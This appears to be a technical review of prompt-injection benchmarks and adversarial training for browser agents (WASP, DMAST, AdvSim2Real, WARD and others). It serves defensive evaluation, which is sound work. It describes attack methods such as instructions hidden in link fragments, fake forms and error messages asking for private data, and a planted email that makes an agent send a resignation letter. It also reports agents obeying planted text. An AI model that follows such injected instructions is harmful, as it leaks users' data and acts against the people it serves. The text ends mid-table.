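The attack text comes in two forms. The plain form claims that the agent must first go to a certain page and do something there to finish the user's task. The second form is for agents that keep no record of earlier pages and would forget the instruction on arrival. It puts the instruction in a link's address, after the # sign. The server ignores that part, but it stays in the browser's address bar, so the agent still sees it on the next page. Combining the goals, user tasks and forms gives 48 cases on GitLab and 36 on the forum, or 84 in all.

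A program checks the site's final state to see whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the agent started to pursue that goal. Another program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that stops at once would otherwise look perfectly secure. The table gives some results from the 2025 preprint.

| Agent | Diversion rate | Attack completion rate | User's task completed under attack |
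|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| The same, with a warning about planted instructions | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pages delivered as tool results | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version), screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| o1, pages delivered as tool results | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The usual summary of the preprint is that agents began to follow the injected text in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, and completed the attacker's goal in 0 to 17%. The 16% and 17% are both 14 of 84, rounded down in one place and up in the other. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives "up to 86%" for partial success and no figure for completed goals.

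Later work doesn't always separate the rate of diversion from the rate of finished attacks. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", which readers will probably take to mean finished attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also counts diversion as success, but says so and calls it erring on the side of caution. That is a sensible standard for testing a defence meant to stop the agent from obeying at all. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) defines both measures.

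### Why weak agents look safe

To see where the attacks failed, Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for all 21 goals under one user task. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the planted text helped the attacker. After that, it often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. In one run, the user wanted a comment on an issue and the attacker wanted the user's profile made public. The agent opened the profile settings, lost track of the attacker's instruction and went back to look for the issue. By then it no longer had the issue's address, so it finished neither task.

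The researchers call this "security by incompetence". The share of started attacks that each agent finished fits their account. GPT-4o finished 1 of 27, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5 of 49, and o1 14 of 72. On ordinary WebArena tasks from the same two sites, o1 also scored highest, at 21%, against 19% for GPT-4o and 2% for Claude. But Claude finished a larger share of its attacks than GPT-4o despite scoring lower on ordinary tasks, and the agents used different software and page views, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competence.

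GPT-4o completed 19% of ordinary tasks but 82.1% of user tasks under attack, because WASP's four user tasks are much easier than WebArena's. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a defence on WASP, describes a similar split, with 37 clean tasks for measuring usefulness and the 84 attacked cases for measuring security. Subtracting one score from the other does not show how much the attack affects task completion. To measure that, the developer has to run the attacked tasks without the attack.

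The agents in the preprint are now old, and newer ones seem to follow planted text on ordinary posts less often, as in Villa and Tan's test on WASP goals. But in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), a strengthened version of the GitLab attacks still succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 17% of runs (±8 points), and in 8% (±8) when the agent had WASP's warning. The ranges overlap, so the benefit of the warning is uncertain. The paper treats both rates as lower bounds, because better attack text could raise them.

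The newest models get low numbers because they mostly refuse the first step, and no longer because they are incompetent. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o clicked the planted button or link in 74.6% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1.9%. The average over all eight models they tested still shows the older pattern, with clicks on 52.4% of planted pop-ups but the attacker's goal completed in only 17.1% of those runs.

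The overall attack success rates for the two newer models, 9.7% and 15.2%, are higher than the click rates because the average includes attacks that add text to the user's own request. GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed 32.5% of these attacks. A developer who only wants to measure attacks in web page text should exclude them.

### Two hundred pairs in the lamp shop

Suppose a developer writes 200 shopping tasks for the lamp shop and runs each twice from the same starting state. The clean run includes a harmless extra review, which the attacked run replaces with an instruction to change the delivery address. The user's task counts as complete if the right item is in the cart, even if the agent changed the address. A separate program checks the address, so the developer can count the runs in which the agent completed the task and also changed the address. A strict verifier would fail those runs. The results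 below are invented.

| Measure | Runs | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, clean | 152 | 76% |
| User's task completed, attacked | 128 | 64% |
| Planted text reached the model | 160 | 80% |
| Agent started to follow it (diversion) | 60 | 30% |
| Attacker's address saved (attack completion) | 18 | 9% |
| Succeeded clean, failed attacked | 33 | 16.5% |
| Failed clean, succeeded attacked | 9 | 4.5% |

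The 30% diversion rate overstates the damage, since the agent never saved the address in 42 of the 60 diverted runs. It also understates how often the agent follows the injected text after reading it. The agent never opened the reviews in 40 runs, and it followed the text in 37.5% of the 160 runs where it read it.

The attack completion rate of 9% may understate the risk, because it depends on how well the agent handles the address form. A weaker agent might start to obey the injection in 100 of 200 runs but save the address in only 2. Its completion rate would be 1%, nine times lower, even though it is easier to fool. Once it learned to fill in forms reliably, that rate could rise towards 50%.

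Clean completion, at 76%, shows whether an agent has become safe by losing the ability to do its tasks, though it doesn't measure attacks. An agent that learned never to open reviews would bring both attack rates to zero, but its clean completion would fall because it could no longer find a lamp that buyers describe as quiet or sturdy.

Completion under attack has the opposite fault, because it counts a run as a success even if the agent also serves the attacker. Of the 18 agents that saved the attacker's address, 12 also put the right item in the cart, so they count among the 128 successes. Only 116 runs completed the task without harm. *AdInject* (2025) reports a real case in which an agent running GPT-4o clicked a planted advert in 76.1% of runs and still completed 55.1% of its tasks, against 53.2% without the advert. Judged by task completion alone, the advert would seem to have had no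 effect.

Of the 42 tasks whose outcome changed under attack, 33 went from success to failure and 9 went from failure to success. A model doesn't make the same choices every time, so some runs would change from success to failure without any attack. The 9 changes in the other direction give an idea of how many, because a planted instruction is unlikely to help with the shopping. Subtracting them puts the size of the attack's effect closer to 24 tasks than to 33. If the attack had no effect, the 42 changes would split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 33 to 9 would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000, so the effect is real.

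The 33 failures have different causes. Suppose 25 of these agents started to obey the review and never returned to the purchase, while the other 8 did not obey it. Some of those 8 may have failed by chance. Others may have noticed the attack and abandoned the order, which protects the address but still fails the customer. Telling these cases apart requires reading the transcripts. The failure count also misses 12 of the 18 successful attacks, because in those runs the agent finished the shopping as well.

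Even 200 pairs leave much uncertainty. With 18 successes in 200 runs, the true attack completion rate could plausibly lie between 6% and 14%, and zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1.5%. Huang and colleagues ran their whole test of one model, Qwen3-VL, three times, with 900 runs each time, and got attack success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. Their headline comparison for this model uses the 14.6% result, against 11.6% for a simpler attacker. The other two results are not clearly higher than the simpler attacker's.

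A developer can split the 9% into stages to see what to fix. The text reached the model in 80% of runs, the agent followed it in 37.5% of those, and the agent finished the job in 30% of the runs where it followed the text. The three rates multiply to 9%. The first depends on where the review sits and how much the agent reads, injection training should lower the second, and the third depends on how well the agent handles the account page.

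## Training an agent against injections in these environments

In the invented lamp-shop results, the agent followed the planted review in 37.5% of the runs where it read the review. Injection training aims to lower that share without making the agent worse at buying lamps. The developer can train against attacks written in advance or against an attacker that keeps changing as the agent learns.

### Attacks written in advance

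To train on a fixed set of attacks, the developer collects pages that contain planted instructions, pairs each page with the action a careful agent would take, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. This is inexpensive, and a person can check the examples before training. But the model never trains against an attacker who changes tactics after seeing it refuse.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven existing defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. One is Meta-SecAlign, whose models learn from fixed examples to prefer a response to the user's instruction over a response to the planted one. The others add warnings, filter the text or look for signs that the text has changed what the model does. The adaptive attacks came from automated attackers that saw the outcome of each attempt and revised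 their wording. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

These gaps are probably overstated, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases to save computing time, while they ran the fixed attacks on all 420. They also used AgentDojo, where the agent calls functions in simulated office, banking, chat and travel tools instead of browsing websites.

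Some gap is still likely, because these defences judge a text by features the attacker controls, such as commands or urgent wording. If a filter rejects an order to change the delivery address, the attacker can present the change as a routine step that someone has already agreed to. But the attacker can't rewrite the user's request, so He and colleagues argue that the agent should check whether its next action follows from that request.

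They also warn that an attacker that learns tends to find one trick that works and repeat it in different words. An agent trained on ten thousand variations of a fake security check would learn little about resisting an attack disguised as a delivery note.

### Rewards for an attacker and an agent

The developer can train a second model to write the attacks instead of writing them by hand. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ARLAS. DMAST, which two of the same researchers later worked on, uses the same rewards. In both methods, the agent's prompt contains an invented person's private data, such as a password and an address, and the attacker tries to make the agent reveal it. The agent and the attacker each get their reward at the end of the run.

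| How the run ends | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the task and keeps the data private | +1 | −1 |
| The agent fails the task but keeps the data private | −1 | −1 |
| The agent reveals private data | −1 | +1 |

The agent loses a point for failing the task, so it can't do well by refusing to act. The attacker also loses a point when the agent fails without a leak, so it gains nothing by making the page unusable. Both papers call this a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but in this case both sides lose.

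Both papers use GRPO, which, like WebHarbor's training run, grades attempts at the same task against each other. In a group of attempts with mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, an attempt with reward *r* has advantage *A* = (*r* − μ)/σ, and training favours attempts with a positive advantage. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts complete the task safely and get a reward of +1, while the other 12 get −1. Then μ is −0.5 and σ is about 0.87, so each safe attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.

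If 12 of 16 attempts at a task fail, those 12 get the same score whether they leaked the password or ran out of steps. If all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from them, even if half of the attempts leaked the password. The agent therefore can't learn to keep data private from tasks that are too hard for it. DMAST trained only on tasks that the agent completed more than 20% of the time without attacks, and on which attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. Another remedy would be to penalize leaks more than other failures.

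An agent that always trains against the newest attacker can also forget how to resist older attacks, which the attacker can then reuse. ARLAS picks the agent's opponent at random from all the attacker's earlier versions, while the attacker trains only against the newest agent.

ARLAS trains on text-only pages in BrowserGym, a software environment for web agents. The attacker's text is inserted at a random line of the page the agent receives, so it has no author and isn't tied to a particular surface. On unseen BrowserGym tasks, the trained agent resisted attacks better than agents trained by the other methods in the comparison. The gains on AgentDojo were small, with attack success falling from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B. A Gemma agent that practised the tasks without an attacker had a higher attack success rate than the untrained model, at 8.0%, consistent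 with the earlier point that a more capable agent may also finish more of the attacker's tasks.

### DMAST's page edits

In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a browser agent, Gemma-3-12B, on MiniWoB++'s small test pages, then tested it on tasks from VisualWebArena's copied sites. The agent reads a screenshot and an accessibility tree at every step.

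The attacker sees the clean page, the user's task and the agent's earlier actions, but not the private data. Before each of the agent's steps, it writes an edit with four parts:

- the element on the page to attach the new content to
- the position, which can be before or after that element, or inside it at the start or end
- the HTML to add, such as a message, a form or a button
- optional styling, which sets the content's size, colour and place on the screen

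A script makes the edit in the browser, where it changes both the screenshot and the tree, and removes it before the next step.

The attacker in DMAST has the powers of a site's owner or an intruder. It can put a working form on top of the real buttons, whereas a customer can add only text inside a review. DMAST therefore trains the agent against strong attacks but gives it little practice against one malicious sentence among twenty honest reviews. A developer who wants that practice could limit the attacker to editing the text of a single review, with no styling.

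The edits also leave a trace in how elements are numbered. In the accessibility trees that Liu and colleagues print, injected elements have higher numbers than the page's own elements, even when the injected ones come first. In one example, a fake form numbered 26 to 30 sits above a date field numbered 17. An agent could learn to distrust numbers that are out of order, and a test that plants text in the same way would not reveal this. Renumbering the elements after each edit would remove the clue.

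The researchers first used this attacker to compare the two page views. They ran the larger Gemma-3-27B on MiniWoB++ for 1,000 episodes per condition, with the edits in the screenshot, the tree or both. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time through the screenshot alone, 24.1% through the tree alone and 35.7% through both. The researchers suggest that safety training has concentrated on text and left models less prepared for deceptive images.

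The screenshot figure may overstate the harm. The agent refers to elements by their numbers in the tree, so it can't select a field that exists only in the screenshot. The scoring program counts a leak whenever private data appear in the agent's action, so some data may have gone into the page's own fields, where the attacker couldn't read them. In the lamp shop, the same rule would count an honest checkout as a leak, because checkout requires the customer's address. The program would have to check which form received the address.

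### DMAST's three training stages

The first stage is imitation. Gemma-3-27B plays the agent in 8,000 episodes and the attacker in half of them. The 12B model then learns to copy the steps from successful runs, about 4,300 by the agent and 3,000 by the attacker. This one model plays both roles, depending on the prompt.

The second stage starts from the 27B model's successful runs on clean pages. For each step, the 27B model creates an attacked version of the page. Another model receives both versions and the correct action, and writes three to five sentences of reasoning that leads to that action without mentioning the attack. The 12B model learns to produce this reasoning and the same action when given the attacked page.

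An agent that has learned to reason as if the fake form weren't there probably won't warn the user about it. Its reasoning also gives a monitoring program no sign of an attack. Developers who want the agent to report suspicious content would need different training examples at this stage.

In the third stage, the agent and the attacker play the game with the rewards above. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempts 48 tasks 16 times each, with at most five steps per attempt. It faces the newest attacker on at least half of the tasks and older versions on the rest. Early attacks were generic requests for login details. After ten rounds, some attacks mentioned items from the user's task. In one run, the attacker first planted a notice that cancelled the user's instruction, then used a false error message to ask for a name and email address.

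The test used 28 MiniWoB++ tasks left out of training and 100 VisualWebArena tasks, all under attack.

| Agent | MiniWoB++: attacks succeeded | MiniWoB++: tasks completed safely | VisualWebArena: attacks succeeded | VisualWebArena: tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| After the second stage | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
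| After all three stages | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Untrained, with a security warning in the prompt | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| After all three stages, with the warning | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

On VisualWebArena, attack success fell from 41.2% to 21.4%, a drop of about three standard errors that is unlikely to be due to chance. Completion rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be due to chance. The improvement on MiniWoB++ is clearer on both measures.

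The security warning reduced attack success more than all the training did. Liu and colleagues argue that it made the agent too cautious to act, and cite the 3.1% completion rate on VisualWebArena. But that rate is about three tasks, compared with six for the untrained model, so the evidence is weak. With the warning in place, training barely changed attack success on VisualWebArena, from 8.2% to 7.2%. The clear benefit of training with the warning was on MiniWoB++, where completion rose from 15.3% to 25.0%.

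Most of the gain in attack resistance came from the third stage. A version that skipped the second stage ended with 11.2% attack success and 23.8% completion on MiniWoB++, within the margin of error of the full method's results. The second stage is therefore optional, at least for a developer with enough computing time for the third.

The test attacker was Gemma-3-27B, which had also supplied the attacks for the first two stages, and it had the same freedom to edit the page. VisualWebArena therefore tested the agent on new sites, but not on an unfamiliar kind of attack surface or against an attacker that adapted to the trained agent.

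### AdvSim2Real's tasks and attacks

DMAST's tasks stay the same throughout training, so the agent learns nothing more from a task once it always solves it. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the websites with a web world model, WebWorld-14B, which can produce a page for any new task. The world model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training. A second frozen model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges whether each run succeeded. The researchers trained three other models: one writes tasks, one writes injections, and one acts as the browser agent. All three start from the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

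The first stage has no attacks. The task writer invents a goal and a starting page, and the agent attempts each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the writer's reward is

*q*(*p*) = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for repeating itself. A task that the agent solves in 3 of 6 attempts earns 1, and one that it solves in 1 of 6 earns about 0.33. A task that it always or never solves earns nothing. The agent then trains on new tasks from the updated writer.

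In the second stage, the task writer is frozen too and the attacker starts to learn. The researchers choose tasks that the agent solves at least half the time and save several clean runs of each. The attacker reads the goal and the first page, then proposes one injection and the step at which it should appear. The program replays each saved run up to that step, the world model generates the next page with the injection included, and the agent continues from there.

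The attacker's reward is the share of successful clean runs that fail once the injection is on the page, again minus a penalty for repetition. If four of six clean runs succeeded and two of those four now fail, the reward is 0.5 before the penalty. The attacker gets no reward for a task that the agent would have failed anyway. However, it can get the full reward just by making the agent fail. In the lamp shop, a review that makes the agent abandon the purchase would earn the same reward as one that makes it send the lamp to a stranger.

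The agent gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, but 0 if the attacker named a specific target action and the agent failed without taking it. This reward distinguishes obeying the attacker from merely failing, which the rewards in ARLAS and DMAST do not. About half of the agent's training tasks contain new attacks, a quarter contain attacks from earlier rounds, and a quarter are clean.

### What AdvSim2Real improved

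The test has 150 form-filling tasks, such as correcting a billing record from information on the page. Each page has two fields that the agent must leave alone and two buttons that it must not press. The attacker sees the current page at every step and chooses when to use its one injection. The attackers were the three saved during training and Kimi-K3, a large commercial model not used in training.

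| Agent | Completed, no attack | Completed, learned attackers | Completed, Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After the first stage (tasks only) | 79.33% | 54.34% | Not tested |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |
| After the second stage alone | 76.67% | 57.04% | Not tested |

About two-thirds of the gain against the learned attackers came in the first stage, before the agent had seen an attack. Skipping that stage lowered the agent's score by 4.67 points on clean tasks but by almost nothing under attack. Training with or without attacks therefore helps, and the benefits overlap. Kimi-K3 did not attack the agent that had finished only the first stage, so it's unclear how much of the 7.72-point gain comes from resistance to injection rather than better form-filling.

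Kimi-K3 is the most useful opponent here because it was not used in training, but each model had only about 300 runs against it. If those runs were independent, a gap of 7.72 points would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. They aren't fully independent, because each task ran twice and 50 of the 150 tasks are close variants of eight others. The researchers also trained the agent only once, so another training run might give a larger or smaller gain.

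The results against the learned attackers are harder to interpret. Each attacker specifies text that should appear on the page, but the world model displayed the learned attackers' exact text in less than 0.5% of runs, compared with 72% to 81% for Kimi-K3. The learned attackers still did harm, since completion was much lower in runs where they requested an injection. The world model may have reworded their text or changed the page in other ways.

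The simulation caused some of the failures. In 13.4% of the cases where an attack turned success into failure, the agent took the same actions as in the clean run and only its final message differed. In one type of case, the world model simulated a failed form submission in response to an injected warning. Hashmi and colleagues also did not check whether each task was still possible after the injection. They measured only completion of the user's task, so a run that also served the attacker could count as a success.

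The judge also made mistakes. During the first stage, it accepted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct total was 21,042.

To check the simulated results, the researchers turned the 150 starting pages into HTML and ran them in a real Chromium browser, where a program inspected the submitted form. Strict success rose from 25.56% for the untrained agent to 44.44% after the first stage. The agent therefore did improve, although both rates are far below the simulated ones. On tasks that require choosing the cheapest item that meets several conditions, such as the lamp task, no browser run passed the check, while the judge had accepted 40% to 58% of the simulated runs.

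The browser runs included neither attacks nor the agents from the second stage, so we have no evidence that the gain in robustness carries over to a real browser. The easiest next step would be to put Kimi-K3's injections into the HTML pages and repeat the test, because the pages and the checking program already exist.

### A separate guard model

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to inspect each page. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard that reads the HTML, the screenshot and the user's request while the agent works, and labels the page as malicious or harmless.

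Its main training set contains about 177,000 examples from two sources. For the first, an agent browsed real websites, and the researchers added pop-ups, banners and other notices to copies of the pages it saw. For the second, they built 20 simulated mail, chat, shopping, social media and collaboration platforms, where the attacks appear in messages, comments and product descriptions. Roughly half the examples are harmless, and many of these contain added text of the same type and in the same position as the attacks.

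A guard reads the attacker's text too, so an attacker can address the guard directly and claim that the page is safe. The researchers added 10,500 examples of this. In the last stage, an attacking model has access to the guard's reasoning and a record of which attempts worked, and another model discards attempts that are unrealistic or harmless. The guard trains on the remaining attacks that got past it.

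The researchers report nearly perfect detection on other teams' benchmarks. They built the guard and designed its main test, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The comparison with the earlier BrowseSafe detector is still informative. BrowseSafe did well on its own developers' benchmark but caught only 19.4% of the attacks in WARD's test, though it raised no false alarms. Some of these attacks appeared only in screenshots, which BrowseSafe can't read, so changing the benchmark can also change where the attacks appear.

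A guard doesn't change the agent's ability to do its tasks, and a developer can update the guard separately. But any attack the guard misses reaches an agent that is no more resistant than before.

### Tool simulators and commercial agents

He and colleagues also built their own training method, RETA. They first train an attacker against a frozen model, giving the attacker extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks didn't cover, and record every successful injection. They then train the agent on the recorded attacks and reward it for completing the user's task, rejecting the planted one and reasoning explicitly about whether its actions match the request. DMAST's examples, by contrast, teach the agent to reason only about the task.

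All of this took place on AgentDojo, without websites. Six types of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one trained model and 3.75% against the other, which matches 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs each. The test is harder than DMAST's because the attackers could revise their text against the finished model, but it is small.

*CoER* (2026) lets the attacker adapt over several turns within a single task. Its environment covers seven subject areas and uses separate programs to check the attack and the user's task. The attacker and the agent train against current and past opponents, and the agent then learns from demonstrations that passed those checks. The researchers report better resistance and more safely completed tasks in their own environment and on outside benchmarks.

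Frontier developers use similar methods on a larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026), from OpenAI, trains an attacking model and the models defending against it at the same time. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company attacks and retrains its own browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before finalizing it.

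In OpenAI's example, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead. Anyone with the user's email address could attempt this attack, so it is more realistic than DMAST's page edits. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this one and released it to all Atlas users. The company gave no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

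### Designing a sound test

An agent should be tested on sites, surfaces and attackers that it did not meet in training. If the developer changes all three at once and attacks succeed more often, the developer can't tell which change was responsible. It is better to change each one separately first, then all three together. For an agent trained on generated shops with malicious reviews, the test could look like this.

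| Test | Site | Surface | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Generated shops from training | Product reviews | The attacker from training |
| New site | WebArena's shop | Product reviews | The attacker from training |
| New surface | Generated shops from training | Seller descriptions and order messages | The attacker from training |
| New attacker | Generated shops from training | Product reviews | A different model |
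| All new | WebArena's forum and GitLab | Posts, issues and comments | A different model that adapts to the finished agent |

WARD divided its real and simulated sites into three groups before any attacks were written: one for ordinary training, one for training against the adaptive attacker and one for testing. Splitting individual pages at random would have put pages from the same site in both training and testing.

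Every attacked task needs a matching clean run, scored with the same separate measures as the 200 pairs in the lamp shop. Some clean pages should also contain harmless instructions that the agent has to follow, because an agent that has learned to ignore every instruction on a page would fail those tasks.

The trained agent needs several comparisons:

- the untrained model
- the untrained model with a security warning in its prompt
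- a model trained for the same number of episodes on the same tasks without attacks

The last of these shows what the attacks added to training on tasks alone. Such training accounted for much of the gain in AdvSim2Real's results, but it made attacks more successful in the AgentDojo test of ARLAS.

The number of attempts in a test also has to match the number a real attacker could make. If each review has a 2% chance of diverting the agent, a customer who gets 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer should therefore report the attacker's success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The test attacker should also have the same limits as a real one. It can see what the agent does on the page, but OpenAI's attacker also reads the agent's private reasoning, which a stranger could not do. That access helps find weaknesses, but it may make the risk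 from a stranger look higher than it is.

Before testing the trained agent, the developer should run the new attacks on the untrained one. If they rarely succeed there, a low rate after training doesn't show that the training helped. It takes about 430 attacked runs of each model to reliably tell a 10% attack completion rate from a 5% rate, more than four times as many as DMAST's VisualWebArena test used. The developer should also repeat the training at least a few times, because one good result may be luck.

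A test set stops being new once its results influence training. If the agent does badly on order messages and the developer adds them to the training shops, the final test needs a surface that the agent hasn't trained on.

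## How closely replicas match live websites

A replica reproduces a site as one visitor saw it on one day. The building instructions for *WebHarbor* require the coding agent to record that visit's time, region, time zone and window size. The live site keeps changing afterwards and also varies by visitor. Researchers have measured how several of these differences affect ordinary browsing, but none of their comparisons included an attacker. The effects on injection training described here are therefore inferences unless accompanied by a measurement.

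### Pages that differ from one visit to the next

Suppose the lamp shop shows the agent the same twenty honest reviews in every training episode. The planted review is then the only unfamiliar text on the page. Over thousands of episodes, the agent could learn to distrust anything it hasn't read before. That habit would work in the replica but fail on a live shop, where customers add reviews every day. Developers can prevent this by switching between several starting databases with different honest reviews.

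Copies age quickly. WebHarbor found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were obsolete, and *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count in which nearly half of Mind2Web's tasks expired within two years. Neither figure shows whether an agent trained on an old copy is easier to attack.

Live sites also change with the visitor. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited a popular live benchmark and found that, depending on the visitor's location, the sports site ESPN shows or hides whole sports and Amazon changes its language. A live shop might also recommend the attacker's lamp to some customers but not others, whereas a replica usually shows everyone the same products.

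If a replica has only one customer, the agent can memorize that customer's real address and reject every other one. It would then pass the address test without learning anything about planted instructions. WebHarbor's instructions call for four accounts on each site, each with its own history, and a developer can create more.

On a live page, the price, reviews and adverts may load at different times. A script in the browser can also insert an attack late, so if everything else in the replica loads at once, an agent could identify the attack by its timing alone. An agent that acts quickly on a live page might also leave before the reviews load and never see an attack placed in them. Adding random delays to harmless elements in the replica addresses both problems.

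### Adverts, cookie dialogs and bot checks

Many replicas contain no adverts, so an agent trained there may see its first banner or pop-up when an attacker plants one. The agent can then earn its reward by avoiding anything that looks like a pop-up. On a live site, the same agent might be unable to close a harmless newsletter offer that covers the "Add to Cart" button.

Akkil and colleagues point out that simulated sites tend to lack the technical features that live sites use to display material such as adverts. These include frames, canvas elements (which draw graphics outside the DOM) and the shadow DOM (which keeps a component's structure separate from the rest of the page). An agent's software may drop text from these features or fail to reach their buttons. If a developer rebuilds an advert as ordinary page text, the agent may read an attack in the replica that its software would have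 dropped on the live site.

Legitimate cookie dialogs are unrelated to the user's request, but the agent often has to answer one before it can continue. An agent that has learned to ignore every unrequested demand on a page may stop there. The replica should therefore include both harmless cookie dialogs and planted ones that ask for something a real one wouldn't, such as a password.

WebHarbor found that bot checks blocked 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. Akkil and colleagues report that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now show CAPTCHAs intermittently, and they consider it unrealistic and ethically questionable to expect agents to get past them. An attacker could disguise an instruction as one of these checks. Developers can add a harmless mock check to the replica and reward the agent for handing control back to the user, which is also the right response to an attacker's fake check.

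A server that recognizes automated visitors can also show them a different page, so the owner of a malicious site could show people a clean page and agents the planted text. This changes little for the agent in training, because it only sees its own version, but it weakens any defence that relies on people noticing the attack. A developer who collects attack examples with an ordinary browser would also miss these pages. None of the studies here measured how common they are.

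### Ranking and moderation

The developer of a replica decides that the planted review exists and where it appears. On a live shop, moderators may delete it, and the ranking may put it on the fortieth page of reviews. The chance that one visit ends in harm is roughly the product of four probabilities:

P(review survives) × P(agent reads it) × P(agent follows it) × P(agent finishes the attack).

In the invented lamp-shop results, the attack succeeded in 9% of runs, with every malicious review staying up and the agent reading it in 80% of runs. If a live shop removed half of such reviews before the agent arrived, and ranked the rest so that the agent read them on only 10% of visits, the attack would succeed on about 0.6% of visits. That is one-sixteenth of the replica's rate, although the agent is just as easy to fool.

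The attacker can recover some of this by posting under hundreds of products or by getting other accounts to vote the review up. If moderation removes blunt commands, the remaining attacks will look more like ordinary reviews, and the agent may follow them more often. Training mostly against blunt commands would prepare the agent for text that a well-run shop would have deleted.

Search results also differ. WebHarbor's instructions call for a search that scores each item by how many of the query's words it contains. If a replica uses only this rule, a seller can reach the top of the list by putting likely search terms in the product's name. Live shops generally also rank by factors such as sales and ratings, which a new seller can't fake as easily. A replica can therefore exaggerate how often an agent opens a malicious listing.

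These consequences are all inferred rather than measured. Measuring them on a live site would require posting test content where strangers could read it, so a site's owner is in a much better position to do it than an outside developer.

### WebHarbor's copies against the originals

WebHarbor offers the most direct comparison between copies and live sites. It tested four agents on the live WebVoyager benchmark and on its own copies of the same 15 sites.

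| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

All four agents scored higher on the copies than on the live websites, but they ranked in the same order on both. The team presents the matching order as evidence that the copies measure the same ability, and attributes the higher scores to fewer blocked pages and fewer outdated tasks.

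Both conclusions should be treated with caution. Four agents can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking about 4% of the time. The matching ranking also depends on a small lead on the copies, where Qwen3-VL-235B beats GPT-5.1 by only 1.7 points, compared with 10.5 on the live sites. That 1.7-point lead could easily be due to chance, even if the copies had as many tasks as WebVoyager's 643. Qwen3-VL-4B's live score also matches one that WebHarbor elsewhere marks as taken from the OpenWebRL paper, so its live and copy runs may not have used the same conditions.

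The comparison covers the same sites but not the same tasks, and a copy may be easier to use because it has fewer products and pages. WebHarbor did not separate the effect of this smaller size from the effect of blocked pages. The difference between copy and live scores ranges from 4.4 to 18.8 points, so a developer can't predict a live score by subtracting a fixed amount from the copy's score.

Other results in the same paper contradict the stable ranking. The paper reports scores for the four small models in WebHarbor's training experiment on both live WebVoyager and WebHarbor's own test of 306 replica tasks. OpenWebRL-4B, which trained on live sites, scored 74.1% on WebVoyager, against 60.2% for the model it started from. On the replica tasks, it scored 19.7%, against 29.1% for its starting model. That reversal is too large to be chance, and it appears in both the verifiers' scores and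 a model judge's. It probably occurs because many of the 306 tasks involve logins and stored changes, which live training mostly left out. At best, the ranking holds when the replica tasks resemble the live ones.

### Training on copies, testing on live sites

WebHarbor also compares OpenWebRL-4B, which trained on live sites, with WebHarbor-4B, which trained on the copies. Both started from the same model and used the same training method, browser controls and scoring model.

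| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% | 53.6% |
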